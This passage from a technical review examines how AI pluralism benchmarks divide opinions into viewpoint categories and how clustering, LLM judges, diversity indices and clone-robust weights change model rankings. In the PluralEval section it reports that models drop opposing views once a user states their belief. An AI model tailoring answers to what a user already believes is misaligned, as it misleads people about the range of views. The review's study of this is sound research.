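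The researchers used the judge to score three newer models on the political questions. Grok 4 got 0.348, GPT-5.1 got 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro got 0.188, the lowest score of any model in the study. In the *Washington Post* test, by contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 percent of its answers, far more than any other chatbot.

These results don't necessarily conflict. They involve different versions of Gemini, different questions and different judges, and the *Post* limited answers to 30 words. The categories also differ, with two sides in the *Post*'s test and up to 19 clusters in OvertonBench. Perhaps most importantly, the *Post* checked whether an answer contained each side's arguments, while OvertonBench measures whether people feel represented. An answer that gives one sentence to each side could pass the *Post*'s test and get a 3 from everyone in OvertonBench.

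Gemini 3 Pro's last place is also uncertain. It scored 0.035 below the next model, DeepSeek V3, which is smaller than the average difference of about 0.05 between the judge's scores and the human scores for the original eight models. The judge was also a Gemini model, so favouritism towards its own family would not explain such a low score.

### Training models for coverage

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* describes a way to train small models to cover more viewpoints. The model answers a question several times and receives a higher reward for answers that match more of the perspectives on a reference list. A program does this matching by measuring how similar sentences are. A smaller part of the reward depends on how distinct the answer's perspectives are from one another.

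Both the reference lists and the models' answers contained near-duplicate perspectives. At first, only 48 percent of the reference lists, which came from ValuePrism, were free of redundancy. Filtering and rewriting raised this to 91 percent. The researchers also allowed each perspective in an answer to match only one item on the list. When they trained a model without this rule, its score on situations with five reference perspectives was 39.4 instead of 54.6. Without the reward for distinctness, answers kept getting longer during training, but coverage improved little.

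The researchers then tested the models on OvertonBench's 60 questions. Training raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 0.337 to 0.428. The much larger GPT-5.4 scored 0.441 when prompted to give several perspectives.

These scores are not comparable with those of Poole-Dayan and colleagues, because the researchers changed the judge's instructions. Their judge checks whether the answer contains at least one clear perspective that matches the participant's view, instead of rating how well the whole answer represents the participant. They say the original prompt often favours an answer that takes one side over an answer that presents several. They also used a different judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

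The clusters, questions and pass mark of 4 stayed the same, but the score now measures whether a viewpoint is present instead of whether people feel represented. The new version is arguably closer to the original definition of Overton pluralism, which requires an answer to contain every reasonable view, but the old version is a better guide to whether people would be satisfied. Researchers could measure how much the change matters by having the same judge score the same answers with both prompts.

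### Whether the clusters are real viewpoints

Poole-Dayan and colleagues checked their clusters by comparing how people voted on statements from their own cluster and from other clusters. On average, people approved of 85 percent of the statements from their own cluster and disapproved of 6 percent. They approved of 49 percent of the statements from other clusters and disapproved of 38 percent.

This is good evidence that the clusters are not random, but the check is partly circular because the algorithm formed the clusters from the same votes. A stronger check would hide some of each person's votes, cluster people by the rest and test whether the clusters predict the hidden votes. The 85 percent figure also excludes one-person clusters, where there is no other member to agree with.

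The 49 percent suggests that many clusters are variations on a shared position. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest the same explanation, that people agree with parts of an argument while rejecting its overall conclusion. The average silhouette score of 0.38 fits this reading. It means, very roughly, that people were 62 percent as far from their own cluster as from the nearest other cluster.

The votes are also sparse. If two people each vote on 10 statements chosen at random from 70, they share 1.4 on average, and about one pair in five shares none. Many participants may have voted on more than the minimum of ten, and early participants had fewer statements to choose from, so the real overlap is probably larger. Even so, some distances between people must depend on very few votes.

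Wu and Bodhwani point out that any such set of viewpoints depends on who proposed the viewpoints and who judged them. They suggest defining a separate set for each group of people. In OvertonBench, separate sets could show whether a model covers the range of opinion among Republicans as well as it does among Democrats, but each question has only about 60 people, which would leave 20 or 30 per party.

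Despite these problems, the method has two advantages over the fixed lists and party labels used in other tests. It can find positions that an evaluator would not have thought to include, such as the one held by the three people who wanted a balance on climate policy. It also lets the people who hold a view judge whether an answer represents it, so a model gets no credit for a caricature.

### Rescoring the models with other clusters

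When Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried pass marks from 3.6 to 3.9, the top three models stayed the same. Among all eight models, changing the pass mark typically reversed the order of about 5 of the 28 pairs. The researchers did not try a pass mark above 4.

They report no similar test for the clusters. They ran 270 clusterings for each question but give scores only for the one with the best silhouette.

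An earlier workshop version of the study comes closest to such a test. It had 100 participants and 30 questions, and it grouped people by three preset stances (liberal, conservative and neutral) instead of by clusters. In the abstract, Poole-Dayan and colleagues report that o4-mini had the highest score and that Gemma did poorly. With clusters, o4-mini again came first on the political questions, but Gemma came fourth of eight. This is mild evidence that o4-mini's lead on political questions does not depend on the clusters. However, the participants and half of the questions also changed, and the workshop version had only about ten people per question.

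Poole-Dayan and colleagues state on their project page that their data and code are public, so other researchers could test how the choice of categories affects the ranking. With each person's ratings and existing cluster label, they could drop one-person clusters, require at least three or five members, or merge neighbouring clusters. To form new clusters, they would also need each person's votes on the statements. Participants also chose a stance on political questions, so researchers could compare three preset categories with the clusters. The answers, questions, ratings and pass mark would stay the same, so any change in the ranking would come from the categories.

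## Viewpoints extracted from written opinions

To cluster votes, researchers have to recruit people to vote on statements. Forums, review sites and debate sites already hold large numbers of written opinions, so some benchmarks take their viewpoint categories from existing text instead. Researchers still have to divide the text into viewpoints, and the way they process it affects how many they find.

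### How text becomes a list of viewpoints

A typical pipeline has five steps:

1. Cut the texts into units, such as sentences or single claims.
2. Make the units comparable. An embedding model can turn each one into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, or a language model can compare the units directly.
3. Group similar units, using a chosen number of groups, similarity threshold or minimum group size.
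4. Keep or drop the units that fit no group.
5. Decide which groups a model's output matches.

The first and third steps determine granularity most directly. The comment "rent control helps current tenants but discourages building" is one mixed view if the unit is a sentence, but two opposing views if the unit is a claim. A loose threshold would group "discourages building" with "reduces the supply of homes", while a strict one would keep them apart. The last two steps also matter, because dropping stray units can remove rare views before scoring, and a judge that accepts near matches effectively merges groups that the third step separated.

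| Benchmark | Source texts | Unit | What forms the groups | What matches output to groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PluralEval | Reddit threads | Claim | A clustering algorithm | An LLM judge |
| Majer and colleagues | Goodreads book reviews | Sentence, then whole review | Two clustering algorithms | The fitted clusters |
| PERSPECTRA | Kialo opinions and Reddit comments | Kialo opinion | Kialo's users and moderators | The model under test |

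### Claims from Reddit threads

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* introduces PluralEval, a scoring method, and WildSCOPE, a dataset of about 1,200 Reddit threads from forums on economics, politics and personal conflicts. In the personal conflicts forum, AITA, people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong.

Mundada and colleagues split each comment into "atomic" claims that each make a single point, then cluster the claims and summarise each cluster. They ask a model to list several opinions on the topic, for example ten, in one answer. An LLM judge then decides which cluster summaries the answer expresses, and the answer's coverage is the share it expresses. If a thread had 20 clusters and each listed opinion matched only one, a list of ten could not score above 0.5.

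The paper's main finding is that coverage falls when the prompt reveals what the user believes, because models leave out opposing views. Revealing the user's belief also reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy in judging which of two AITA clusters had received more votes, from 77.4 to 71.2 percent.

The clusters are the same whether or not the user states a belief, so a change of categories cannot explain the fall in coverage. The choice of clusters can still affect how far coverage falls. A model that replaces opposing views with extra reasons for the user's side would lose less coverage if that side were split into many clusters.

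In the paper's public peer reviews, one reviewer praised the method for splitting comments into claims, because this makes long comments easier to compare with model answers. But the reviewer doubted that the resulting clusters were distinct, saying that "morally right" and "socially acceptable", for example, might be paraphrases. Mundada and colleagues replied that human annotators preferred their clusters to those of a leading alternative method 65.5 percent of the time. That comparison shows the clusters are better than the alternative's, but it doesn't measure how many duplicates remain.

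The reviewer also asked for evidence that people find higher-scoring answers more pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues objected that annotators would need to know every viewpoint in the crowd to judge this. Poole-Dayan and colleagues avoid the problem by asking participants only whether an answer represents their own view.

### Book reviews at two levels

Majer and colleagues used 1,500 human reviews of each of 100 books. For each book, they clustered the sentences from 1,000 reviews and kept the other 500 reviews for comparison. The algorithm, HDBSCAN, finds dense groups of similar sentences and discards sentences outside them, which may include the most unusual opinions. A model covers a cluster if at least one sentence from the model's reviews falls into it.

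They then clustered whole reviews. They counted how many of each review's sentences fell into each sentence cluster, and used k-means on these counts to sort each book's reviews into five groups. Each group therefore represents a typical mix of points instead of a single point.

Five models, all now outdated, reviewed the same books. The table shows the percentage of clusters their reviews covered with a plain prompt and with prompts that assigned a different persona to each review.

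| Model | Sentence clusters, plain | Sentence clusters, personas | Review clusters, plain | Review clusters, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 71.8 | 97.9 | 28.5 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8 | 92.2 | 31.7 | 38.4 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 72.7 | 75.6 | 43.4 | 39.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59.3 | 69.1 | 38.4 | 44.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.4 | 65.5 | 35.9 | 50.4 |

With personas, ranking the five models by sentence clusters gives exactly the opposite order from ranking them by review clusters. Gemini comes first on sentence clusters and last on review clusters, although both scores use the same reviews. With the plain prompt, the order reverses only partially. OLMo 2 1B leads on both, while Gemini drops from second on sentence clusters to last on review clusters. Human reviews covered 97.6 percent of the review clusters, far more than any model's reviews.

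Gemini's reviews may mention nearly every point people raise but combine those points in much the same way each time. The reversal doesn't isolate the effect of the categories, because the score also changes from measuring whether a point appears anywhere to measuring whether a whole review has a certain mix of points. Coverage of review clusters also varies a lot between books, with standard deviations of 13 to 20 percentage points, so the small gaps in the middle of that ranking may be due to chance.

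A model can reach 97.9 percent coverage and still express rare views less often than people do. For example, if 5 percent of human sentences complain about a book's ending, a model covers that cluster even if only one in a thousand of its sentences does. Gemini's answer shares still differed from the human ones, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.12. Its sentences had an entropy of 4.49 bits, compared with 5.02 for people, which is equivalent to about 22 equally common clusters instead of 32.

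To check that the clusters made sense, Majer and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to find the odd one out in sets of five sentences, four from one cluster and one from another. It succeeded 94.6 percent of the time in the easiest version of the test and 72.4 percent in the hardest, compared with 20 percent for guessing. They also checked that models could have learned from such reviews. A web crawl used to train the OLMo models contains an estimated 150,000 Goodreads reviews, and 77 of the 100 books appear in it.

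The clusters are therefore coherent, but some group sentences by topic rather than opinion. When Majer and colleagues read the errors, they found a cluster with opposite sentiments. If one cluster holds both praise and complaints about an ending, a model can cover it with praise alone. Models tended to be more positive than people. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, GPT-4.1's reviews averaged 0.92 with the plain prompt and 0.66 with personas, while human reviews averaged 0.03.

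### Counting and matching opinions

PERSPECTRA avoids clustering because Kialo's users have already separated the opinions. Nie and colleagues matched each of the 762 opinions with similar Reddit comments, and GPT-4o used the comments to write five versions of the opinion, each about 100 words long. The researchers tested 12 models and human annotators on three tasks. The models are all old, and newer ones may do better.

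| Task | Best model | GPT-4o | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the distinct opinions in a passage | 36.2% | 29.2% | 44.0% |
| Match a text to the right opinion | 85.4% | 74.8% | 90.6% |
| Match it to any opinion on the right side | 95.0% | 81.2% | 94.3% |
| Say which side a mixed passage favours | 76.4% | 76.4% | 85.6% |

The finding that models overestimate the number of opinions comes from the hardest passages, the 47 out of 500 where all 12 models miscounted. Their counts for these passages were too high 71.5 percent of the time and too low 24.6 percent of the time. One passage contained eight texts that expressed only four opinions, and models typically counted far more than four.

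People also found it hard to count the viewpoints in a passage. Their counts were off by 1.01 on average, slightly more than GPT-4o-mini's 0.94. So the difficulty lies partly in the categories, because careful readers do not reliably divide a passage the way Kialo's users did.

If an LLM judge lists the viewpoints for a coverage score and splits one too finely, the score can fall for an answer that omits that viewpoint and rise for one that covers all its parts, as with any split category. When a judge instead counts the views in a model's own output, splitting too finely rewards repetition, because the judge can count one point worded three ways as three views.

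Models were better at identifying a text's side than its exact opinion. One text argued that trophy hunting pays for conservation and also mentioned money for local communities, which made it easy to confuse with a separate opinion about local benefits. An LLM judge is therefore likely to apply a two-sided taxonomy more reliably than a list of seven or eight opinions. Models still made errors on the two-sided task, and 20 of the 34 mixed passages that every model got wrong conceded a point to one side before arguing for the other.

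### When a language model names the categories

*When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon et al., 2026) shows how much a list of viewpoints can depend on the model that produces it. Four models read the same 1,260 public comments on a US proposal about which foods shops must stock if they accept food benefits. Each model recorded whether the writer of each comment supported the proposal and named the main argument in one or two words. The table gives averages over five wordings of the instructions. The last column converts the entropy of these themes into an effective number of themes.

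| Model | Correct on support or opposition | Themes | Effective number of themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.7% | 237 | 64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.5% | 232 | 64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.3% | 162 | 39 |
| Mistral Medium | 95.6% | 137 | 36 |

All four models were good at telling support from opposition, yet the same comments look nearly 80 percent more diverse with Gemini's themes than with Mistral's. The models agreed on the main theme for only 1.4 percent of comments. Part of this disagreement is wording, since the labels for one comment included "Access", "Food Access" and "Reduced Access".

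Agreement rose to 29.9 percent when the models had to choose from 17 categories written by experts. The effective number of themes fell to about five for every model, and Gemini went from the highest entropy to the lowest. Even with this fixed list, the models chose the same category as a human coder for only 41 to 70 percent of comments.

The instructions for splitting text into claims also affect how many claims are found. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured the diversity of factual claims in the output of 27 models and compared three prompts for extracting those claims. The prompt they chose had the highest average claim quality, 4.69 out of 5, but missed about four times as many claims as the most complete prompt, which scored 4.58.

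Wright and colleagues put two claims in the same cluster only if each implies the other. "The policy reduces violent crime" implies "the policy reduces crime", but not the reverse, so the two would go in different clusters. They acknowledge that this standard is strict and ignores partial overlap. The standard suits their subject better than viewpoints, because two people who made these claims about crime would probably feel that they agreed.

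### Errors in matching answers to viewpoints

Mundada and colleagues' LLM judge agreed with human raters on 80 of 100 pairs of answers and viewpoints. In most of the 20 disagreements, the judge was too lenient, accepting opinions that were on the same topic but differed in substance. If the judge called half of the pairs matches, more than a fifth of those matches were wrong.

Leniency raises low scores more than high ones. If c is an answer's true coverage and f is the share of absent viewpoints that the judge wrongly accepts, then, ignoring the viewpoints it wrongly rejects:

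measured coverage = c + f × (1 − c)

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports error rates for an LLM judge on a different task, checking answers against lists of required elements. The judge accepted 10.4 percent of absent elements and rejected only 0.1 percent of present ones. At these error rates, true coverage of 0.20 would be measured as 0.28, and true coverage of 0.80 as 0.82.

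Mundada and colleagues argue that leniency doesn't affect their comparisons because it applies to every model. That holds if the false-match rate f is the same for every model, but a model that writes in general terms may attract more false matches than a specific one. If a specific model has a true coverage of 0.30 and an f of 0.10, it scores 0.37. A vaguer model with a true coverage of 0.25 and an f of 0.20 scores 0.40 and ranks higher.

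Splitting can also cause matching errors. In a test on legal documents, *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) attributes 34 of an LLM judge's 212 errors to dividing answers into different units than the human experts did.

LLM judges tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than adding independent judges would. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges. The ten therefore provide about as much information as 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5 independent judges.

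### Reruns with other settings

Majer and colleagues kept more dimensions of the sentence embeddings in some runs and describe the results as comparable or worse. They report scores for only one embedding model and only five review clusters, so it is unclear whether Gemini would still come last with ten clusters.

Tests in related fields suggest that changing the embedding model affects how high the scores are more than how they rank. *How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?* (2026) scored the same descriptions of groups of research papers with two embedding models. One model gave higher coverage throughout, but the ranking of the methods stayed similar. *RAILS* (2026), which tests a method for clustering text, found that changing the language model affected the clusters far more than changing the embedding model. Viewpoints may be harder to separate than the reference categories in these tasks,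 such as academic subjects.

Najera and colleagues tested whether models changed their labels for 40 comments after seeing other models' labels. They grouped similar labels at three thresholds, which produced 66, 52 or 36 clusters. Gemini kept to its original cluster most often with 66 or 52 clusters, but GPT-5.4 did so most often with 36. The models' ranking by how often they introduced an entirely new theme was the same at all three thresholds. Because the labels stayed fixed while the threshold changed, this comparison does test the effect of granularity, but it measures how models revise their labels rather than how many views they cover.

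No threshold gave fully satisfactory clusters. Najera and colleagues merged the 52 clusters into 34 by hand. They also had to split a cluster that combined "healthy food access", an argument for the proposal, with "reduced food access", an argument against it.

*Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark of perspectives drawn from textbooks, includes scores from a second judge, GPT-5.6 Terra. It acknowledges that nobody has fully tested whether its categories are robust to other clustering settings.

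### Whose writing supplies the viewpoints

None of these collections is a representative sample of a population. People who hold an opinion but never post it are missing from all of them, and each source has further gaps.

A reviewer of PluralEval pointed out that Reddit's users are disproportionately male. Mundada and colleagues agreed and said they would describe their results as specific to Reddit. Majer and colleagues used English-language reviews written up to 2017, which rules out text from modern chatbots but also excludes later readers. They chose only books with more than 1,500 reviews, so the opinions are about popular books.

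Kialo's users determined which opinions PERSPECTRA includes. Nie and colleagues took at most 100 comments from each Reddit thread, starting with those with the highest net upvotes, so unpopular comments in long threads had little chance of influencing the texts. GPT-4o wrote the final versions.

Public comments to a government can include many copies of the same letter. Of the 1,260 comments that Najera and colleagues studied, 475 were near-copies of nine form letters. If an evaluator weighted viewpoints by the number of comments, those nine letters would account for 38 percent of the score. Counting each letter once would avoid that, but it would give the hundreds of people who sent them the weight of only nine people.

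## Measures that use similarity between views

Almost every score described so far can change when an evaluator counts two opinions as one view instead of two. A partition-robust measure would solve this problem because it changes little when someone divides the same views differently, but no useful measure can be robust to every division. If merging two categories never changed a score, an evaluator could keep merging until one category contained every view, and the score would stay the same. But with only one category, an answer that presents six positions on gun control gets the same score as an answer that presents one, and a divided population gets the same score as a unanimous one, so the score cannot measure diversity.

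An evaluator can still set a weaker requirement, that the score should not change when a category is split into views that don't really differ. Splitting "stricter gun laws" into "stricter gun laws" and "tougher gun laws" should not affect the score, but splitting it into background checks and weapon bans perhaps should. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator needs a measure of how similar two views are.

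### Diversity scores that discount similar views

Ecologists have the same problem, because biologists sometimes reclassify one species as two. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity* (2012), proposed a formula with two inputs. One is the share pᵢ of each species, and the other is a similarity Zᵢⱼ for each pair of species, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The formula starts from how ordinary each species is:

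(Zp)ᵢ = Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ

This is the average similarity between a member of species i and a randomly chosen member of the community. The less ordinary the members are on average, the higher the diversity:

D = [Σ pᵢ (Zp)ᵢ^(q − 1)]^(1 ÷ (1 − q))

The user chooses q. The higher it is, the less rare species count. As q approaches 1, the formula becomes:

D = 1 ÷ [(Zp)₁^p₁ × (Zp)₂^p₂ × …]

If different species have nothing in common, this is the effective number of categories, 2^H.

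The same calculation works for opinions. In an invented population, 40 percent of people want stricter gun laws, 30 percent want to keep existing laws and 30 percent want to repeal most of them. If the three views have nothing in common, the diversity is 1 ÷ (0.4^0.4 × 0.3^0.3 × 0.3^0.3) = 2.97. If an evaluator merges the last two views into "protect gun rights", the diversity falls to 1.96.

If the evaluator keeps all three views but gives "keep" and "repeal" a similarity of 0.8, the ordinariness of each rises from 0.3 to 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.54, and the diversity is 2.09. Splitting "protect gun rights" in two then adds only 0.13 to the score instead of 1.01.

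With a similarity of 1, the split doesn't change the score, because each half is exactly as ordinary as the undivided category was and the two shares add up to the original share. *Entropy and Diversity* points out that the measure is also continuous, so splitting a category into nearly identical parts leaves the score nearly unchanged. Shannon entropy lacks this property, because under the chain rule it rises with any split that leaves some answers in each part.

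Accounting for similarity can also reverse a diversity ranking. Leinster and Cobbold compared butterflies in the canopy of an Ecuadorian rainforest with butterflies nearer the ground. If the six species are treated as having nothing in common, the canopy has a diversity of 3.68 and the lower level 3.21, with q = 2. But 72 percent of the canopy butterflies belong to one genus. If species of the same genus are assigned a similarity of 0.5, the canopy scores 2.43 and the lower level 2.84.

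Leinster and Cobbold admit that 0.5 is arbitrary, but they argue that setting every similarity to zero is just as much a choice, and one that ignores what biologists know. With the same counts, any similarity above about 0.2 would reverse the ranking.

### The Vendi Score

The formula does not need species at all. Leinster and Cobbold suggest using it for microbes, where biologists can compare two samples but often can't say where one species ends and another begins. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, developed a related measure for machine learning that also works on individual items. It takes n texts, makes a table of the similarity between every pair and divides the table by n. The eigenvalues λ of this table add up to 1 and show how the variation among the texts is spread over independent directions. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

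Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

It equals n if the texts have nothing in common and 1 if they are all identical.

In the gun-control example, ten people could split four, three and three among the three views. With a similarity of 0.8 between "keep" and "repeal", the non-zero eigenvalues are 0.54, 0.40 and 0.06, and the Vendi Score is 2.38. The table compares the two measures at other similarity values.

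| Similarity of "keep" and "repeal" | Leinster and Cobbold, q = 1 | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.97 | 2.97 |
| 0.5 | 2.33 | 2.75 |
| 0.8 | 2.09 | 2.38 |
| 1 | 1.96 | 1.96 |

Splitting a category into identical parts changes neither measure, but splitting it into similar parts affects them differently. At a similarity of 0.8, about two fifths of the split's effect remains in the Vendi Score, compared with an eighth in Leinster and Cobbold's measure.

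Researchers now often use the Vendi Score on language models. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) asked a panel of models questions with no single right answer and treated the score as an effective number of voices. It used cosine similarity between text embeddings, which are lists of numbers. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

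A similarity-based score depends heavily on the embedding model. Sixteen answers with a similarity of 0.9 between every pair have a Vendi Score of 1.76. If a different embedding model gave every pair a similarity of 0.5, the same answers would score 7.10. For this reason, *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compares systems only under the same embedding model.

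The Vendi Score measures how varied a model's answers are, which is different from coverage or distributional distance. It needs no human data, so it doesn't show whether anyone holds those views. Friedman and Dieng warn that random noise can score highly.

### Weights that near-duplicates share

Coverage with equal weights rewards splitting, so near-duplicate viewpoints should share a weight instead of each getting a full one.

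This idea comes from voting theory. In 1987 Nicolaus Tideman introduced independence of clones, the requirement that adding a duplicate of a candidate should not change who wins. The Borda count, which gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower, fails this requirement. If three voters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, A wins by 3 points to 2. If a duplicate of B then enters and every voter ranks it just below B, B wins by 7 points to A's 6.

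Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, found the same weakness in a standard way of training language models on human preferences. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and an algorithm gives each answer x a reward r(x) that explains their choices. The usual algorithm, the regularised maximum likelihood estimator, picks the rewards that minimise:

−Σ P(x beats y) × log [e^r(x) ÷ (e^r(x) + e^r(y))] + (λ ÷ 2) Σ r(x)²

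P(x beats y) is the share of comparisons between x and y that x won. The first sum is small when the rewards predict these shares well. The second sum penalises extreme rewards, which guarantees that a solution exists. Here λ sets the size of the penalty.

This estimator ranks answers by their average win rate against all answers in the data, much as the Borda count does. Duplicates of a weak answer therefore help whichever answer beats it most often.

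Procaccia and colleagues' solution gives each answer a weight, which is the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer in the data. They multiply each comparison by the weights of both answers, and each penalty term by the weight of its answer. They prove that adding a near-duplicate answer then has little effect on the rewards if annotators value similar answers similarly and every pair has enough comparisons.

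Procaccia and colleagues illustrated the problem with descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o-mini, which also simulated annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. When the researchers added near-duplicates to the data, the topic with the highest reward under the standard estimator changed from romance to art. The rewards from the weighted estimator barely changed. The researchers say the example does not show how common such duplicates are in real preference data.

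A flaw in their weights is that almost identical answers can count very differently, as one of their own examples shows. Three answers sit at corners of a square, and the one at the top right has a weight of 0.375. When a near-duplicate is added a short distance to its left, the original's weight falls to 0.025 and the near-duplicate gets 0.395. The pair's total is reasonable, but the near-duplicate counts about sixteen times as much as the original.

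### What clone-robust weights can guarantee

Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, criticise these weights for that reason and start instead from a list of requirements. They have in mind the tasks in an AI benchmark or the questions in a voting-advice application, but the requirements apply equally to viewpoints:

- **Positivity:** every view gets some weight.
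- **Symmetry:** views in equivalent positions get equal weights.
- **Clone fairness:** views that are close together get similar weights.
- **Continuity:** moving the views slightly changes the weights only slightly.
- **Locality:** adding a near-duplicate changes only the weights of views near it.

A stronger requirement, which Berriaud and Wattenhofer call class continuity, is that a group of near-duplicates together gets exactly the weight that one of them would get alone. They prove that this requirement conflicts with symmetry and clone fairness.

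Suppose one view is far from a tight group of three. The lone view gets a weight of about 1/2, and the group shares the other half. If the three are equally far apart, each gets 1/6 by symmetry. If two of them are instead much closer to each other than to the third, the pair counts as one view, so its members get 1/8 each and the third gets 1/4. Both arrangements are possible however tight the group is, so views that almost coincide can get very different weights. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore gave up class continuity and kept the weaker requirement of locality.

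They also found weights that satisfy all five requirements, by treating every point in space as a voter who divides one vote equally among the views within a distance r. A view's weight is its share of all the votes. For example, suppose three views lie on a line at positions 0, 5 and 5.2, with r = 1. The view at 0 gets all the votes from a stretch of length 2, and the other two share the votes from a stretch of length 2.2. The weights are about 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26, so the two near-duplicates together have 0.52, compared with 0.67 under equal weights.

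This construction needs ordinary straight-line distance. It doesn't always work for other distances, such as the number of statements on which two people vote differently. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, extended the approach to any distance. In its simplest version, their method has four steps:

1. Choose a radius and link all views that are no farther apart than that.
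2. Put views with exactly the same links in one class, counting each view as linked to itself.
3. Give every class the same weight and divide it equally among the members.
4. Repeat for every radius from 0 to a maximum, α, and average the weights.

With α = 1, the three views on the line get 0.47, 0.27 and 0.27, almost the same as before.

The researchers designed this method for news feeds, where an attacker can post thousands of variants of one message. They prove an upper limit on the attacker's share of the feed. This limit depends on how different the variants are from one another, not on how many there are. In a simulated feed, 20 variants of one post took up almost half the space under equal weights, but about as much as a few independent posts under the new weights.

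The method also reduced the weight of six similar posts from independent users, because the distance between posts doesn't show whether they come from a campaign or from real agreement. Clone-robust weights are therefore unsuitable for distributional pluralism, which depends on how many people hold each view, but they suit Overton coverage, where each view should count once. They would also help with material such as the public comments on food benefits, where hundreds of people sent copies of nine letters.

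None of these three papers applies its weights to a list of viewpoints, but the earlier example of two chatbots shows what would happen. Answer A led by 2/3 to 1/3 until the evaluator split "protect gun rights" into the four reasons that answer B gave, which put B ahead by 4/6 to 2/6. Suppose the four reasons lie at a distance d from one another, no greater than α, and all other views are more than α apart. With the four-step method, the scores are:

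coverage of A = 2/3 − d ÷ (3α)

coverage of B = 1/3 + d ÷ (3α)

A wins if α is greater than 2d, and B wins if α is less than 2d. The weights remove the sudden jump between the two category lists, but the evaluator's choice of α still determines the winner.

### Coverage of individual human responses

Another option is to compare a model's outputs with what individual people wrote, without using a list of viewpoints, as Yang and colleagues do in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*. They split human responses into equal reference and held-out samples and convert every text into an embedding. They then set a radius equal to the median distance from a reference response to its 15th nearest neighbour in the reference sample. A reference response counts as covered if at least one model output lies within that radius of it.

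In one example, people suggest four uses for a rope: "lasso cattle", "lasso cows and steer", "create a swing" and "wear it as a belt". A model that suggests lassoing cattle and making a swing covers three of the four. Both lasso responses count because two people gave them, so the score already weights ideas by how common they are, and nobody has to decide whether cattle and cows are one category or two.

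The held-out sample shows how well an equal number of other people would cover what the first group wrote. This comparison matters because even a second group of humans misses some of it.

Yang and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, each at two temperatures (a setting that controls how random the output is). The models were asked to list uses for a rope, name ten unrelated words and write Harry Potter fan fiction. The table shows average coverage.

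| Task | Human responses | Models | Held-out humans | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 4,000 | 0.352 | 0.889 | 0.396 |
| Ten unrelated words | 1,000 | 0.386 | 0.894 | 0.432 |
| Fan fiction | 4,000 | 0.467 | 0.885 | 0.527 |

The models' outputs rarely fell outside the human range. Between 94 and 98 percent lay within the radius of some human response, compared with 90 to 93 percent of held-out human responses. The models mostly reproduced common ideas and missed unusual ones. On the rope task, the best setup reached 70 percent of human coverage overall but only 41 percent among the most unusual 30 percent of responses. Pooling the outputs of all ten setups gave the models ten times as many attempts as the humans, but they reached only about 79 to 89 percent of human coverage, depending on the task.

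In the fan fiction, 89 percent of the human passages that the best setup covered named characters from the books, compared with 60 percent of those it missed. Part of the gap may arise because the human texts were excerpts written for a fan community, while the models wrote complete short stories on request.

These tasks test creativity rather than disagreement. Someone who suggests using a rope as a belt doesn't object to using it as a swing, so the study cannot show how well the method would separate opposing political views. Yang and colleagues suggest free-text survey answers as a future application.

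### When opposite opinions look alike

All these measures replace the choice of categories with a choice of distance, and the distance between two texts can badly misrepresent how much their opinions differ. *ArguAgent* (2026) describes a classroom tool that groups students for discussion. The tool first used an OpenAI embedding model, text-embedding-3-small, to sort students' claims. The model gave a high similarity to "Objects DO change shape" and "Objects DON'T change shape", because both are about objects changing shape. A language model replaced it and separated the two positions more reliably.

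An error like this could make a divided population look unanimous. If half the population wants stricter gun laws, half opposes them, and an embedding gives the two positions a similarity of 0.9, Leinster and Cobbold's diversity is 1.05, close to the minimum of 1. A clone-robust weighting would make the two positions share a weight, and Yang and colleagues' method could count an argument for stricter laws as covering someone who opposes them.

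Procaccia and colleagues used the same OpenAI model for the descriptions of Paris. This was sensible in that case because the simulated annotators cared about topics. On a contested political question, the model could treat opposing answers as clones.

Text embeddings often contain information about people's positions, but differences in topic can obscure it. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) found that about 20 dimensions of an ordinary text embedding were enough to recover people's preferences in data from public deliberations. An evaluator could measure the distance between views using only those dimensions.

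*Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis* (2026) compares the premises of two arguments and what follows from their conclusions, instead of using ordinary text similarity. This should keep "do" and "don't" apart. But two people who support the same policy for different reasons would count as only partly similar, so the evaluator still has to decide whether the score should measure positions or reasons, just as they would with a list of categories.

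### Changing the similarity measure

Most tests of how much these choices matter come from studies of how varied or original language models' writing is. The largest differences appear when the embeddings capture different properties of the text. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 human essays with about 800 by language models on the same topics. With an embedding of meaning, the Vendi Score was 89.0 for people and 83.8 for models, a gap of 6 percent. With an embedding of style, the same essays scored 3.3 for people and 1.57 for models, so the human essays were more than twice as diverse in style.

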